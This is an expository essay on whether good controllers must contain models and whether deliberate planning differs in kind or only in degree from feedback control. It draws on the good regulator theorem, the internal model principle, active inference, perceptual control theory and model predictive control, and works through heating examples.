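Much of this construction looks like a difference in degree. The Smith predictor already has one simulation, and a rival simulation adds another. Comparing it with the sensor reading takes the same subtraction any controller uses to find its error, and keeping a running score of past mismatches closely resembles integral action. Detached use is harder to get this way. The device has to run a simulation with one command while the heater receives another, keep the result, and compare it with other results before choosing what to do. An engineer could build that from familiar parts too, but would have to change how the parts were connected, not just increase the gain, speed or memory of the earlier controllers.

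## Whether every good controller must contain a model

Kennaway's claim that control requires no model seems to contradict the good regulator theorem, one of the best-known results in cybernetics. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that regulation requires modelling, which most people then regarded as one useful method among others. They also concluded that a brain must model its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently for survival. Their proof supports much weaker claims, and later authors have obtained stronger results only by adding conditions or changing what "model" means.

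### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby consider a system that can be in any of several states, each with a fixed probability. The regulator responds with an action, and the state and the action together determine an outcome. All that matters about the regulator is how likely it is to take each action in each state. It succeeds if the outcomes vary as little as possible, which Conant and Ashby measure by entropy:

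H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of the outcome z. Entropy is the average number of bits it takes to identify the outcome, so it is zero when the outcome is always the same.

The three equally likely nights from the running-total example can serve as the system. Suppose the regulator chooses one of three ways of heating the room and keeps to it all night. The room then settles at these temperatures:

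| Night | Heater at 2 degrees an hour | Heater at 3 | Heater at 2 and stove at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, window shut | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Frosty, window shut | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Mild, window open | 13.3 | 20 | 20 |

A regulator that always runs the heater at 2 produces three different temperatures, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. One that always runs it at 3 produces 20 degrees on two nights out of three and 30 on the other, which lowers the entropy to 0.92 bits. One that uses 2 on the mild night with the window shut and 3 on the other two always brings the room to 20 degrees, so the entropy is zero.

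Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible entropy always takes the same action in the same state, so its action is a function, h, of the system's state. In the example, h assigns 2 to the mild night with the window shut and 3 to the other two states.

The proof depends on what happens when a regulator chooses an action at random. Suppose it heats correctly on frosty and open-window nights, but on the remaining night it tosses a coin between 2 and 3. The room then settles at 20 degrees on five nights out of six and at 30 on the sixth, and the entropy is 0.65 bits. Moving some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one always lowers the entropy. If the entropy is already minimal, no such shift is possible, so all the actions the regulator might take in a given state must lead to the same outcome. It could still toss a coin on frosty nights between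 the heater at 3 and the heater with the stove, because both give 20 degrees. Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity and remove it by keeping only one of the two actions. They acknowledge that a regulator with the coin would be equally successful without being a model, so by their own account "every" in the title is too strong.

It is also doubtful whether h is a model. Conant and Ashby call it one because the regulator's actions are the system's states seen through a mapping. But h only lists what to do on each kind of night, which makes it a policy, a rule that assigns actions to what the regulator observes. John Wentworth makes this objection in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), pointing out that by Conant and Ashby's standard, a device that passes on the system's state unchanged is a model of the system. The proof also assumes that the regulator knows the state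 perfectly, so it never has to work out from evidence whether there is frost. A panel with three switches, each wired to a heat setting, would satisfy the theorem. Similarly, *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the main result correct but trivial.

Low entropy is also an odd measure of success. If the heater also had settings of 4 and 4.5, a regulator could hold the room at a stifling 30 degrees on all three nights, and the temperature's entropy would be zero. Conant and Ashby begin by defining a set of good outcomes, but they don't use it in their proof's criterion.

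Conant and Ashby were mainly interested in regulators that respond to a disturbance before it causes an error. They considered regulation by error, which is how a thermostat works, "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because something has to go wrong before the regulator can respond. Their example is a cow, which regulates its temperature in both ways. If its blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But when ice-cold air blows over the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. This second kind of regulation resembles the heater with an outdoor thermometer. Conant and Ashby say that the theorem covers both kinds, but its conclusion that the regulator's action depends on the system's state is already obvious for a thermostat, which senses only the state of the room.

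### Memory and a goal that arrives later

Wentworth repairs the theorem in stages. He first gives the regulator evidence about the system instead of the state itself, and replaces the goal of low entropy with high expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If one bulletin reports clear skies and another a northerly wind, but both make the probability of frost 0.3, the best action is the same after either. The simplest optimal regulator therefore responds to the evidence only through the posterior, the probabilities that the evidence supports. It behaves as if it worked out the posterior and then chose an action, but it may only be a table that pairs bulletins with actions.

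Wentworth adds a memory to get a model inside the regulator. The regulator receives some evidence, stores a summary of it and loses access to the original. Later it receives further information that determines what is at stake, and then it acts. In the frost example, suppose the evening bulletin gives the probability of frost as 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. The regulator stores a note, and at midnight the owner reports whether burst pipes would cost 10 or 5. Preheating costs 2, so it is worthwhile whenever the probability of frost times the cost of a burst exceeds 2.

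| Probability of frost | Best action if a burst costs 10 | Best action if a burst costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Wait | Wait |
| 0.3 | Preheat | Wait |
| 0.5 | Preheat | Preheat |

If a burst always cost 10, the note could be a yes or no, because 0.3 and 0.5 require the same action. With both costs possible, no two rows of the table are alike, so the note has to distinguish all three probabilities. If memory is scarce, the note should contain nothing more, so the bulletins about clear skies and a northerly wind should produce identical notes.

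Wentworth proves in general that the stored summary corresponds one-to-one with the posterior over the system's states. His proof needs four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives in at least two stages, and the regulator must carry some of it forward.
- The regulator stores as little as it can while remaining optimal.
- For any two different posteriors, some later message would make different actions best.

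This is a much better candidate for a model than h. The note concerns the weather, and until midnight it doesn't commit the regulator to heating or waiting. The theorem does not determine the note's form. It could be the number 0.3, which the regulator later multiplies by the cost, or the letter B, which the regulator looks up in a list that reads "preheat at 10, wait at 5". Both notes carry the same information about frost and lead to the best action in every case the table covers. If the owner reported a cost of 7, a regulator with the number could work out that preheating was worthwhile, since 0.3 × 7 is 2.1, but a regulator with the list would have no entry for it. An installer would have to add an entry for each new cost. So Wentworth's conditions require the information to be in the device, but not in a form that the device can calculate with.

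The conditions are also demanding. Few real regulators are exactly optimal, and fewer still store the bare minimum. (Theorems about agents that pursue many goals relax the demand for perfection.)

### Controllers that can generate the disturbance

Control engineers have their own theorem about models, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in 1976. It applies to a controller that must bring the error to zero for a whole class of disturbances, and must keep doing so if the properties of the system change slightly. Francis and Wonham showed that such a controller must use feedback from the quantity it controls, and that the feedback loop must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances. The copy must be able to produce signals of the same form as the disturbances even when the error is zero. The controller therefore contains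 a model of how the disturbance behaves, which may be very different from a model of the room.

Integral action is the simplest case. A constant disturbance, v, satisfies dv/dt = 0. The controller's running total of the error, q, satisfies dq/dt = error, which becomes the same equation, dq/dt = 0, when the error is zero. The total can therefore stay at any value without an error to sustain it, so the heater can keep replacing whatever constant amount of heat the room loses.

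Now suppose that the outdoor temperature swings smoothly between −10 and 10 degrees every 24 hours. To keep the room at exactly 20, the heater would have to supply

2 − sin(ωt)

degrees an hour, where t is the time in hours and ω is 2π/24. An integral controller cannot do this. With no error its total stays constant, and a constant total produces constant heat. With the gains used earlier, 0.9 on the error and 0.25 on the total, the room goes on swinging by about 0.8 degrees on either side of 20. Higher gains make the swing smaller but never remove it.

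The remedy is to add a component that can produce a 24-hour wave. Call its state z, and let it obey

d²z/dt² = error − ω²z

while the heater adds heat in proportion to dz/dt. When the error is zero, this is the equation of a frictionless pendulum making small swings. It continues indefinitely with a period of 24 hours, and its swings can have any size and timing. The reason the error disappears is much the same as for integral action. A lasting 24-hour error would push the oscillator in time with its own motion, as a parent pushes a child on a swing, and the correction would grow every day. The room can settle into a steady pattern only when that error has gone. In this simple room, the loop is stable for any positive gain on the oscillator. But the frequency has to be right, and an oscillator with a period of 20 hours would leave some of the daily swing in place.

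The oscillator is a model even by Kennaway's strict definition, because its position and speed are related in the same way as the daily variation in the weather and its rate of change. The running total has only one variable and is at best a trivial model. Kennaway's claim therefore needs a qualification. Control in general requires no model, but removing a daily error completely, and keeping it at zero when the room changes, requires something in the controller that behaves like the daily cycle. The proportional heater doesn't need this because it leaves an error. The heater with the outdoor thermometer needs no oscillator either, but it doesn't correct for a change in the room. If someone opens the window when it is 0 degrees outside, that heater keeps supplying 2 degrees an hour and the room cools to 13.3.

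Hepburn and Wonham later extended the principle beyond linear systems. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) restates this version in terms of states and transitions and identifies four assumptions behind it. The first is that the controller does not affect the source of the disturbances. The second is that the system eventually reaches its target states from any starting point and stays there. The third is that, once the system is in those states, the controller runs on its own, regardless of what happens in the room. The fourth is that each state of the environment then occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

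Given these assumptions, every state of the environment corresponds to a state of the settled controller, and the correspondence holds as time passes. For example, if the oscillator starts in the position that corresponds to the weather at six in the morning and runs for an hour, it reaches the position that corresponds to the weather at seven. Baltieri and colleagues find the last assumption hard to justify. Without it, they can still show that the controller models the whole system, itself included, but not that it models the environment alone. They also point out that many working controllers violate the third assumption. If a sensor is noisy and the target is a range of temperatures, the controller has to keep reacting to keep the temperature within it.

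### Controllers as Bayesian reasoners

A Bayesian reasoner starts with a view of what is likely and revises it as evidence arrives. If simple controllers were Bayesian reasoners, the difference between a thermostat and the agent in the frost example would look much more like one of degree. Several authors have shown that controllers can be described this way, but they differ in how much they attribute to the device.

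Baltieri and colleagues obtain such a description by reversing the correspondence in the internal model principle. For each state of the controller, they treat the set of all corresponding environment states as the controller's belief about the environment. The belief specifies which states are possible but assigns them no probabilities. The settled oscillator's belief might be that the outdoor temperature is at the 6 a.m. point in its cycle, and an hour later that it is at the 7 a.m. point.

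This belief yields predictions, but Baltieri and colleagues explain that observations make no difference to what the settled controller believes next. They call this a simplistic form of Bayesian reasoning. A wall clock likewise keeps time without responding to observations. The errors did set the size and timing of the oscillator's swing while the controller was settling, but the theorem concerns only what happens afterwards.

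*PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) gives a Bayesian description of ordinary industrial controllers, which combine the proportional, integral and derivative (PID) terms. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience which holds that an organism reduces the mismatch between what it predicts and what it senses by changing its predictions (perception) and by changing the world (action). Applying the theory requires a generative model, which is an account of how the hidden state of the world produces the sensor readings.

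Baltieri and Buckley choose a generative model in which the controlled quantity returns very quickly to the set point of its own accord and the sensor adds some noise. They give this expectation much more weight than the sensor. In the room, the estimated temperature would then stay close to 20 even when the sensor read 15. Since the estimate hardly moves, only action can reduce the mismatch. Leaving out the derivative term, the rule for action comes to

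rate of change of heating = π₀ × error + π₁ × rate of change of error

The numbers π₀ and π₁ are the model's precisions for the readings of the temperature and its rate of change. A higher precision means less assumed noise. An integral controller follows the same rule, with the integral gain in place of π₀ and the proportional gain in place of π₁. In the room, the integral gain is 0.25 and the proportional gain is 0.9.

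The derivation is sound, but the belief it attributes to the controller is peculiar, because a room at 15 degrees does not return to 20 by itself. The model also assumes that an action changes a quantity, its speed and its acceleration by equal amounts, which Baltieri and Buckley acknowledge need not be true. They argue that a controller can work well with an inaccurate model. In a related simulation from *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019), a controller moved a block to its target even though it estimated the block's position and velocity very inaccurately. The controller's model contained an imaginary spring and damper that pulled the block to the target.

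An estimate that stays at 20 whatever the sensor reads is just a set point. The running total does follow the weather, but the derivation makes it part of the action, not the belief. The precisions are also hard to find in the device. If an engineer doubles both gains, the description implies that the controller now treats its sensor as more reliable, even though the sensor is unchanged and the controller has received no new information about it. The controller has no other estimate to compare with the one at 20, and it cannot try out an action before taking it.

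The Bayesian description can still be useful to engineers. Gains are notoriously hard to choose, and Baltieri and Buckley use the description to derive a method by which a controller adjusts its own. In their simulation of a car's cruise control, the adjusted controller responded faster to an outside force but became more sensitive to noise in its readings. This controller also carries out more of the reasoning in the Bayesian description. It stores a precision and revises it in response to its errors, whereas the ordinary controller has only a fixed constant that an observer calls a precision.

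Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg applied active inference to the Watt governor in 2020, so even van Gelder's example has a Bayesian description. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes being a model from having one. To an outside observer, the governor may be a model of its environment, but it does not have a model that it uses to make inferences. The paper connects having a model with imagination and with thinking about situations that are not actual. It also proposes that we have good reason to say a system has a model if saying so leads to new, testable predictions. By that test, the Bayesian description of an existing integral controller gives us little reason to say that the controller has a model, because its equation already determined everything it would do.

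Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can interpret any device that succeeds at regulation as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. A device succeeds at regulation if there is a set of acceptable combined states of the device and its environment that the two never leave once they are in it. The belief assigned to each state of the device is the set of environmental states that can occur with it in those combined states.

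For example, suppose a thermostat controls a room that warms by one degree at each step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off when the sensor reads 21 or more, turns it on at 19 or less, and otherwise leaves it alone. The acceptable temperatures are 19, 20 and 21. If the heater is on at 20, the room warms to 21 and the heater goes off. The room then cools through 20 to 19, the heater comes on, and the cycle repeats. The only combinations of heater state and temperature that occur are on at 19 or 20 and off at 20 or 21.

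An observer can therefore say that the thermostat believes the room is at 19 or 20 when it is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off. These beliefs change as they should. From 19 or 20, one step of heating leads to 20 or 21. If the sensor then reads 21, the thermostat switches off, and its new belief, 20 or 21, is true. A perfect reasoner would conclude that the temperature is exactly 21, but Virgo and colleagues allow a system to forget information as long as its beliefs don't rule out the truth.

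The observer chooses where the device ends and its environment begins, which states count as acceptable, and which set of combined states to use. The observer can also choose an environment other than the real one. If the same thermostat would also regulate a greenhouse, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about the greenhouse while it hangs in the living room. But not every device allows this sort of interpretation. If someone reversed the thermostat's wiring so that it heated a warm room and let a cold one cool, the temperature would always leave the acceptable range, and the observer could not interpret the thermostat as correctly believing that its goal was satisfied.

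Virgo and colleagues accept that some of these interpretations are trivial. A doorstop that holds a door has only one state, so its "belief" never changes, however complicated the door's surroundings are. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one has beliefs that change with the evidence, and those changes affect the outcome. Most regulators fall somewhere between the two, and the theorem doesn't measure where. For this reason, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice to begin designing a regulator by building a model.

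The thermostat is a slightly better case than the doorstop because the belief attributed to it changes with the sensor reading. That belief even covers two incompatible possibilities, 19 and 20 degrees. But the device has a single switch, with no separate part for each possibility, so it cannot weight one above the other or work out what would follow from each. The switch position that an observer interprets as the belief also turns on the heater, so the thermostat cannot "believe" that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees without heating it.

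## The case that deliberate choice is a richer form of feedback control

Defenders of the view that deliberate choice is a richer form of feedback control argue that purposive behaviour is error correction. In their account, engineers or evolution can gradually add prediction, memory and layers of feedback loops to a thermostat, and these extend error correction without replacing it. They conclude that planners and thermostats lie far apart on the same scale, which they can hold without claiming that a thermostat believes or plans anything.

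### Purpose as error correction

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined purpose by dividing behaviour into successively narrower classes. Behaviour is any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, and it is active when the thing supplies the energy itself. Active behaviour is either random or purposeful, purposeful behaviour either uses feedback or doesn't, and behaviour with feedback either predicts or doesn't. A clock is orderly, but it isn't purposeful because it isn't working towards any final condition. Only prediction comes in degrees. The other divisions are yes-or-no, and Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that singling out one feature for each was arbitrary. So the classification gives less support than people often suppose to the view that controllers and agents differ in degree.

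Their evidence about humans came from voluntary movement. Someone who lifts a glass of water chooses to drink, and the movement follows without their choosing which muscles to contract. In patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, until the water spills. A machine with a badly damped feedback loop fails in the same way, overshooting and then overcorrecting. The comparison came naturally to them because, according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

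A striking snake fits less well. They classed its strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, because the snake moves too fast for its eyes to guide it once the strike has begun. Yet they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback, because some signal from the goal is needed "at some time". The snake does have to see the frog before it strikes, but a signal that only starts a movement doesn't correct an error in it.

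The orders of prediction have a problem too, because going up them adds more paths to a single forecast but never a second forecast that contradicts the first. A stone-thrower foresees the target's path and the stone's, and can combine them because both will happen. The frost agent has to keep its two nights apart because only one of them can happen.

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked the definitions one by one. He noted that the definition of behaviour counts a still object as behaving if the objects around it move. The definition of purposeful behaviour requires it to end in a "definite correlation" with some other object or event, but doesn't define "correlation". His most damaging objection in that year's exchange was that people pursue things that don't exist. An alchemist looking for the philosopher's stone has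 a purpose, but the stone sends him no signals and there is no distance between them for him to reduce.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener held that a scientist must be able to recognise purpose from the act itself. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their example of a car following a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical senses and controls were steering it instead of a person. Perhaps it would make none while the chase lasts. But if a passer-by shouts that this is the wrong man, a human driver can brake, even though the steering loop's error, the distance to the man, hasn't changed.

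Taylor answered that people don't need to watch their own behaviour to find out what they are trying to do. He thought purpose involves beliefs and desires, but he used "belief" broadly. A man whose chair collapses had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Nahas (2025) makes a related objection in *Organisms as Agents*, that a goal must originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it. A torpedo's goal, like a knife's function, comes from its makers and users. That may well be right, but it concerns whose goal it is, not how a system pursues it. A bacterium could have its own goals and still pursue them only by correcting errors.

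William Powers, who developed perceptual control theory from the 1950s onwards, had a better answer to the case of the alchemist. In *Analysis of Purposive Systems* he argued that a living control system can be organised only around its inputs, because it can detect the effects of its actions only through them. Its set point is a signal inside the organism that specifies what it is to perceive, so the signal doesn't have to come from outside. The alchemist's set point is the sight of lead turning into gold, and his error is the difference between that and the lead he still sees.

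Powers also held that an organism's inputs contain every consequence of its actions that could matter to it. This is harder to accept, because someone who buys life insurance acts for the sake of events he will never perceive. A follower of Powers can reply that the buyer is controlling a present perception, namely that he has provided for his family. But he has that perception only because he has worked out what would happen to them if he died.

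### Loops that set targets for other loops

Error correction needs a target, and in the early examples the target is already set. *Information Processing* reproduces Wiener's description of picking up a pencil. He wrote that once we have determined to do it, the amount by which we have not yet picked it up decreases at each stage, so the decision comes before the loop begins. *Foundational issues of network models in biology* (2026) raises a similar difficulty about the steersman, whose Greek name Wiener used to coin "cybernetics". A steersman can change his destination as a result of trial and error, but also simply because he wants to.

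Powers replied in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception* that wanting is itself the output of a loop. In his hierarchy, higher loops act by changing the set points of lower ones. Spinal reflexes show why an animal needs this arrangement. They hold a limb in place against anything that pushes it, and they would also resist the brain's attempts to move it if the brain didn't do so by changing the position they maintain.

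A house could work the same way. Suppose a second loop is to keep the outer wall at 10 degrees, and it sets the room's target at

20 + 2 × (10 − wall temperature)

If the wall falls to 8, the room's target rises to 24 and the ordinary thermostat heats the room to match. The wall loop never controls the heater directly. A third loop could adjust the figure of 10, and more loops could be added above that. The current version of the theory has eleven levels, from the intensity of a sensation up to a person's principles and self-concept.

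The lower levels have good experimental support. When people use a mouse to keep a cursor on a moving target, a model that moves the cursor at a speed proportional to the error reproduces their movements to within 4 per cent of their range. In a 1986 experiment by Richard Marken, volunteers used two paddles to keep three lines evenly spaced, and a small hierarchy of control loops matched their behaviour with a correlation of nearly 0.99. But tracking tasks provide an error at every moment and never require a choice between plans. Models of the higher levels, where planning would have to happen, remain conceptual or rudimentary.

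Steven Byrnes found the same weakness in a more recent theory. "The Mind in the Wheel", a 14-part series by the blog Slime Mold Time Mold, explains motivation through "governors", feedback loops for hunger, thirst and other needs that vote on what to do. In *Re SMTM*, Byrnes replies that he sometimes avoids drinking water so that he won't need to urinate later. The governor for urination should drive this decision, but its error is zero at that moment. Byrnes allows that he may have misunderstood the proposal here. The wall loop in the house also does nothing on the mild evening, because the wall is still at 10 degrees.

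A habit might explain the water, if enough uncomfortable car journeys had taught him not to drink before setting out. His other example is harder to explain that way. The series proposes that a gate blocks weak votes, so a slightly hungry person stays at home. Byrnes thinks no gate is necessary, because going out for a meal and watching television are competing plans, each with advantages, and slight hunger is only a small reason to go out. In his account, the governors contribute to a reward signal, learning from reward shapes voluntary action, and the brain values each plan by its expected consequences. He therefore keeps the loops, but they supply what matters to the person instead of choosing the action.

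Not all of his objections weaken the gradualist's case. He points out that the brain cells most closely linked to hunger respond to several hormones and affect pain tolerance, body heat and motivation, with no clear set point or error signal. This only requires a broader notion of feedback. A more serious objection is that calling every pleasure a corrected error explains nothing, because we can always invent the error afterwards. For example, we could say that a beautiful view corrects a shortage of beautiful views. The frost agent's "error", a difference in expected cost, is easier to defend because we can calculate it independently, but the loop still needs something to do that calculation.

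Powers proposed a mechanism for this. Normally a higher loop sends a set point down to a lower one, which acts until the perception matches. In his "imagination mode", a switch sends the requested perception straight back up without any movement, as if the lower loop had already succeeded. The higher loop could then try out one course after another. This is the detached use that the Smith predictor lacked, and to get it Powers had to add a switch and a store of remembered perceptions, since more levels of the ordinary kind would not have been enough.

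Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who compares apes and children, takes a similar step from biology. In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022) he describes agency as feedback control with tiers added above it. Lizards, standing in for early vertebrates, pursue goals and decide whether to go ahead with an action. Mammals such as squirrels also have an executive tier that supervises this process. With it they can hold back an action, imagine several alternatives and their likely results, and choose one. Great apes have a further tier that monitors the executive one, and humans also regulate themselves by standards they share with others. All of this is supervisory control, so Tomasello's account supports the idea of one family. But he treats these as distinct types of agency, and the ability to imagine alternatives arrives with the executive tier.

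Brains seem to have evolved by adding new circuits to older ones. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts language-model agents with brains, in which newer circuits rarely replace older controllers but bias and coordinate them. Reflexes in the spinal cord and brainstem keep posture and breathing stable, the cerebellum adds predictions that compensate for delay, and an expanded cortex adds flexible planning and the evaluation of actions not taken. On this account, brains predict because prediction improves control. This is good evidence about what planning is for and what it is built on. It leaves open whether planning is the same operation as the older control loops, since one process can serve another without being the same kind of process.

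In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea explicitly treat agency as a matter of degree. They call a system goal-directed if it returns to its course after a disturbance and can find that course from different starting points. In their account, the direction comes from a larger structure around the system. Dung beetles, for example, use the polarised light of the sky to walk straight away from a dung pile, and they get lost if an experimenter blocks their view of the sky. A rock falling down a well is also goal-directed, but only barely. Agency begins when the directing structure is inside the system, and it increases with the number and depth of the levels there. A bacterium has a little agency because it controls its own flagellum, the whip-like tail that propels it.

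Depth is a reasonable measure of how much a system governs itself but a poor measure of deliberation, since twenty levels of loops that only react would outrank two levels that compare possible outcomes. Ashby saw this difficulty early. Drack and Pouvreau (2015), in *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"*, quote his warning that we can't treat a richly connected system as a set of more or less independent feedback circuits. He wrote that we can't determine what the whole will do from its parts until we know how they are coupled.

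### From a proportional controller to a planner

Engineers have built the intermediate cases, which makes it possible to see where hypotheses come in. Start with the proportional heater, which acts on whatever its sensor reads, and suppose the sensor is unreliable. A Kalman filter, named after the engineer Rudolf Kalman, combines each reading with a prediction. From its last estimate and the heat supplied since, it might predict that the room is now at 19 degrees. It also stores a variance for the prediction, the average squared error that it expects, which we can take to be 1. The sensor reads 17, with a variance of 3. The filter calculates a gain of its own,

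K = 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25

and moves its estimate a quarter of the way towards the reading:

19 + 0.25 × (17 − 19) = 18.5

The variance of the new estimate is 0.75 × 1, or 0.75. The heater now responds to an error of 1.5 degrees instead of the 3 degrees that the sensor alone would have shown.

This looks very much like a feedback loop. The filter multiplies a difference by a gain to get a correction, but it corrects a number in its memory rather than the temperature of a room. If the noise and the room's properties stay constant, the gain K also settles to a constant, and an engineer could replace the filter and the controller with one fixed formula that calculates the heat from past readings.

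The filter nevertheless has two features of a hypothesis that simpler controllers lack. An estimate of 18.5 with a variance of 0.75 represents a range of possible temperatures, only one of which can be correct, and each reading changes their probabilities. But when the system is linear, the noise follows a bell curve and the penalty rises with the square of the error, the best controller uses only the average, so it heats exactly as it would if the room were certain to be at 18.5. The filter also bases its predictions only on heat the room has received, not on heat it might receive.

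Model predictive control, which engineers developed for refineries and chemical plants in the 1970s, removes that last restriction. The controller simulates many possible sequences of actions and scores each one. It carries out only the first action of the sequence with the best score, then takes a new measurement and starts again.

Suppose the room is at 20 degrees, it is 0 outside, and the heater can run at 0, 2 or 4 degrees an hour. Each degree of heating costs 1 this hour and 3 in the next. The room must be at 19.5 or more at the end of each hour, and to keep the sums easy it loses a tenth of its starting temperature every hour. There are nine possible sequences for the two hours, and four of them let the room get too cold. The controller compares the other five:

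| Heating this hour, then next hour | Temperature after each hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2, then 2 | 20, then 20 | 8 |
| 2, then 4 | 20, then 22 | 14 |
| 4, then 0 | 22, then 19.8 | 4 |
| 4, then 2 | 22, then 21.8 | 10 |
| 4, then 4 | 22, then 23.8 | 16 |

The controller turns the heater up to 4 although the room is already at its target temperature. If someone then leaves a door open and the room reaches only 21, a second hour without heat would take it to 18.9, so the controller drops the rest of its plan and heats again. It is a feedback controller because it uses each new measurement to correct what it does next.

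This controller simulates actions it never takes, but it has only one forecast of the weather and the prices. An engineer can give it two forecasts, one with frost and one without, attach a probability to each, and have it choose the sequence of actions with the lowest expected cost. If the modified controller simulates only one step ahead, it performs the same calculation as the frost agent.

| Controller | Makes predictions | Holds rival possibilities | Revises them | Simulates actions it does not take |
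|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | No | No | No | No |
| Proportional with a Kalman filter | Yes | Yes, as a spread | Yes | No |
| Model predictive, one fixed forecast | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Model predictive, with a filter and several weighted forecasts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gradualist can add a neat piece of mathematics. Imagine that fixed heating already replaces what the room loses, and that a planner decides how much extra heat, v, to supply over the next hour. It wants to keep both the remaining error and the extra heat small, so if the present error is e, the cost is

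(e − v)² + v²

This is lowest when v = e/2. However many values of v the planner simulates, it ends up doing what a proportional controller with a gain of 0.5 does without simulating anything. In 2002 Bemporad, Morari and colleagues proved a much more general result for linear systems with squared costs. Limits on the heater or the temperature only divide the planner's rule into regions, each with its own linear formula, so an engineer can work out all the formulas in advance and store them in a table.

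So some planners behave exactly like a patchwork of simple controllers, but someone has to do the planning before the table exists. If extra heat becomes more expensive and the quantity to minimize changes to (e − v)² + 3v², the best choice is v = e/4. The planner switches to it at once, while the proportional controller keeps using a gain of 0.5 until someone changes the setting. The relay that preheats the wall whenever the forecast exceeds 0.2 would also keep its threshold until someone changed it.

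Could a path of small steps still contain a new operation? Take the simulation inside a Smith predictor, which receives the same command as the heater, and let an engineer blend in a different one:

simulated command = (1 − a) × actual command + a × alternative command

At a = 0 nothing has changed, and at a = 1 the device simulates only the alternative. The engineer can raise a smoothly and as slowly as he likes, but the device gains a new operation as soon as a exceeds zero, because it then simulates something it is not doing.

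A gradualist could insist that a missing wire is just a wire of strength zero, so the engineer who adds one has only increased a quantity. This description is plausible for brains, because much learning consists of changing the strength of existing connections. But if the strength of every possible connection counts as a quantity, then a radio and a pocket calculator made from the same board of components also differ only in degree, and hardly anything differs in kind.

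### Thermostats with beliefs

Gradualists have also argued from the way we describe machines. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that a simple thermostat has three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or all right) and one goal (that the room should be all right). It has no beliefs about the weather or even about whether the heating is on. McCarthy knew that nobody needs this vocabulary to understand a thermostat. He wanted the theory to include the trivial case, much as mathematicians count 0 and 1 as numbers although nobody needs a number system to deal with an empty set.

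Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who defended explaining systems by their beliefs and desires, discusses McCarthy's thermostat in "True Believers" (1981). He argues that its beliefs are hardly about temperature, because if the same device were connected to a boat's engine, its "too cold" would become "too slow" with no change inside. He then imagines giving it eyes to notice shivering people, ears so that someone can tell it how cold it is, enough geography to conclude that a house in Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and more ways of getting heat. Each addition reduces the number of jobs the device could do equally well, until in practice only one interpretation of its inner states makes sense, but there is no particular moment when it begins to represent the world.

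John Searle thought this approach was wrong from the start. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he objected that McCarthy was attributing beliefs to a piece of metal on the wall in the same literal sense in which our children have them. Beliefs can be strong or weak, hesitant or dogmatic, but a thermostat's states can't. Searle held that the study of the mind begins with the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that implies otherwise must be false.

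This argument against McCarthy mostly restates the disagreement. It also doesn't count against Dennett's claim that there are intermediate cases, since one can deny that the plain thermostat has beliefs and still be unsure about the enriched one. But Searle's passing observation that the three "beliefs" have no strengths is important. A device that can only be in one of three states can't be 30 per cent confident of anything.

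Dennett called the difference one of degree, but so great that understanding the inner workings of a simple system gives us very little insight into those of a complex one. His enriched thermostat also differs from the ordinary one in what its states are about. A device with information about Winnipeg could use it to compare ways of heating the house, or it could have a fixed response to the word "Winnipeg". Its states would be about the cold in either case. So a gradual increase in what a system's states are about doesn't by itself produce a gradual increase in planning.

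### Identity as the outermost loop

Any planner needs a standard for ranking its plans. The frost agent was given its costs from outside, but a defender of feedback may hope to show that such standards come from another feedback loop. Richard Ngo offers an idea of this kind in his February 2026 essay *On Goal-Models*, where he treats a goal as a model of how someone wants the world to be, rather than a score for every possible outcome. An architect with a cathedral in mind may be unable to say how much worse one flawed version would be than another, but can keep moving the building towards the ideal. On this view, a goal works much like a very detailed set point.

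Ngo grants that this kind of steering works best near the goal. A chief executive can keep a company on course, but a school student who hopes to become one is too far away to steer, and has to choose between plans by how likely each is to succeed. Ngo takes this contrast between steering and choosing from Abram Demski's distinction between control and selection. The outermost loop may still be a control process, even though Ngo finds it tempting to treat choice as the outer loop and control as the inner one. He argues that the criteria for choosing come from people constantly controlling their identities. Someone who thinks of himself as good, successful or loved picks the goals and plans that fit, and looks away from evidence that he is none of these things.

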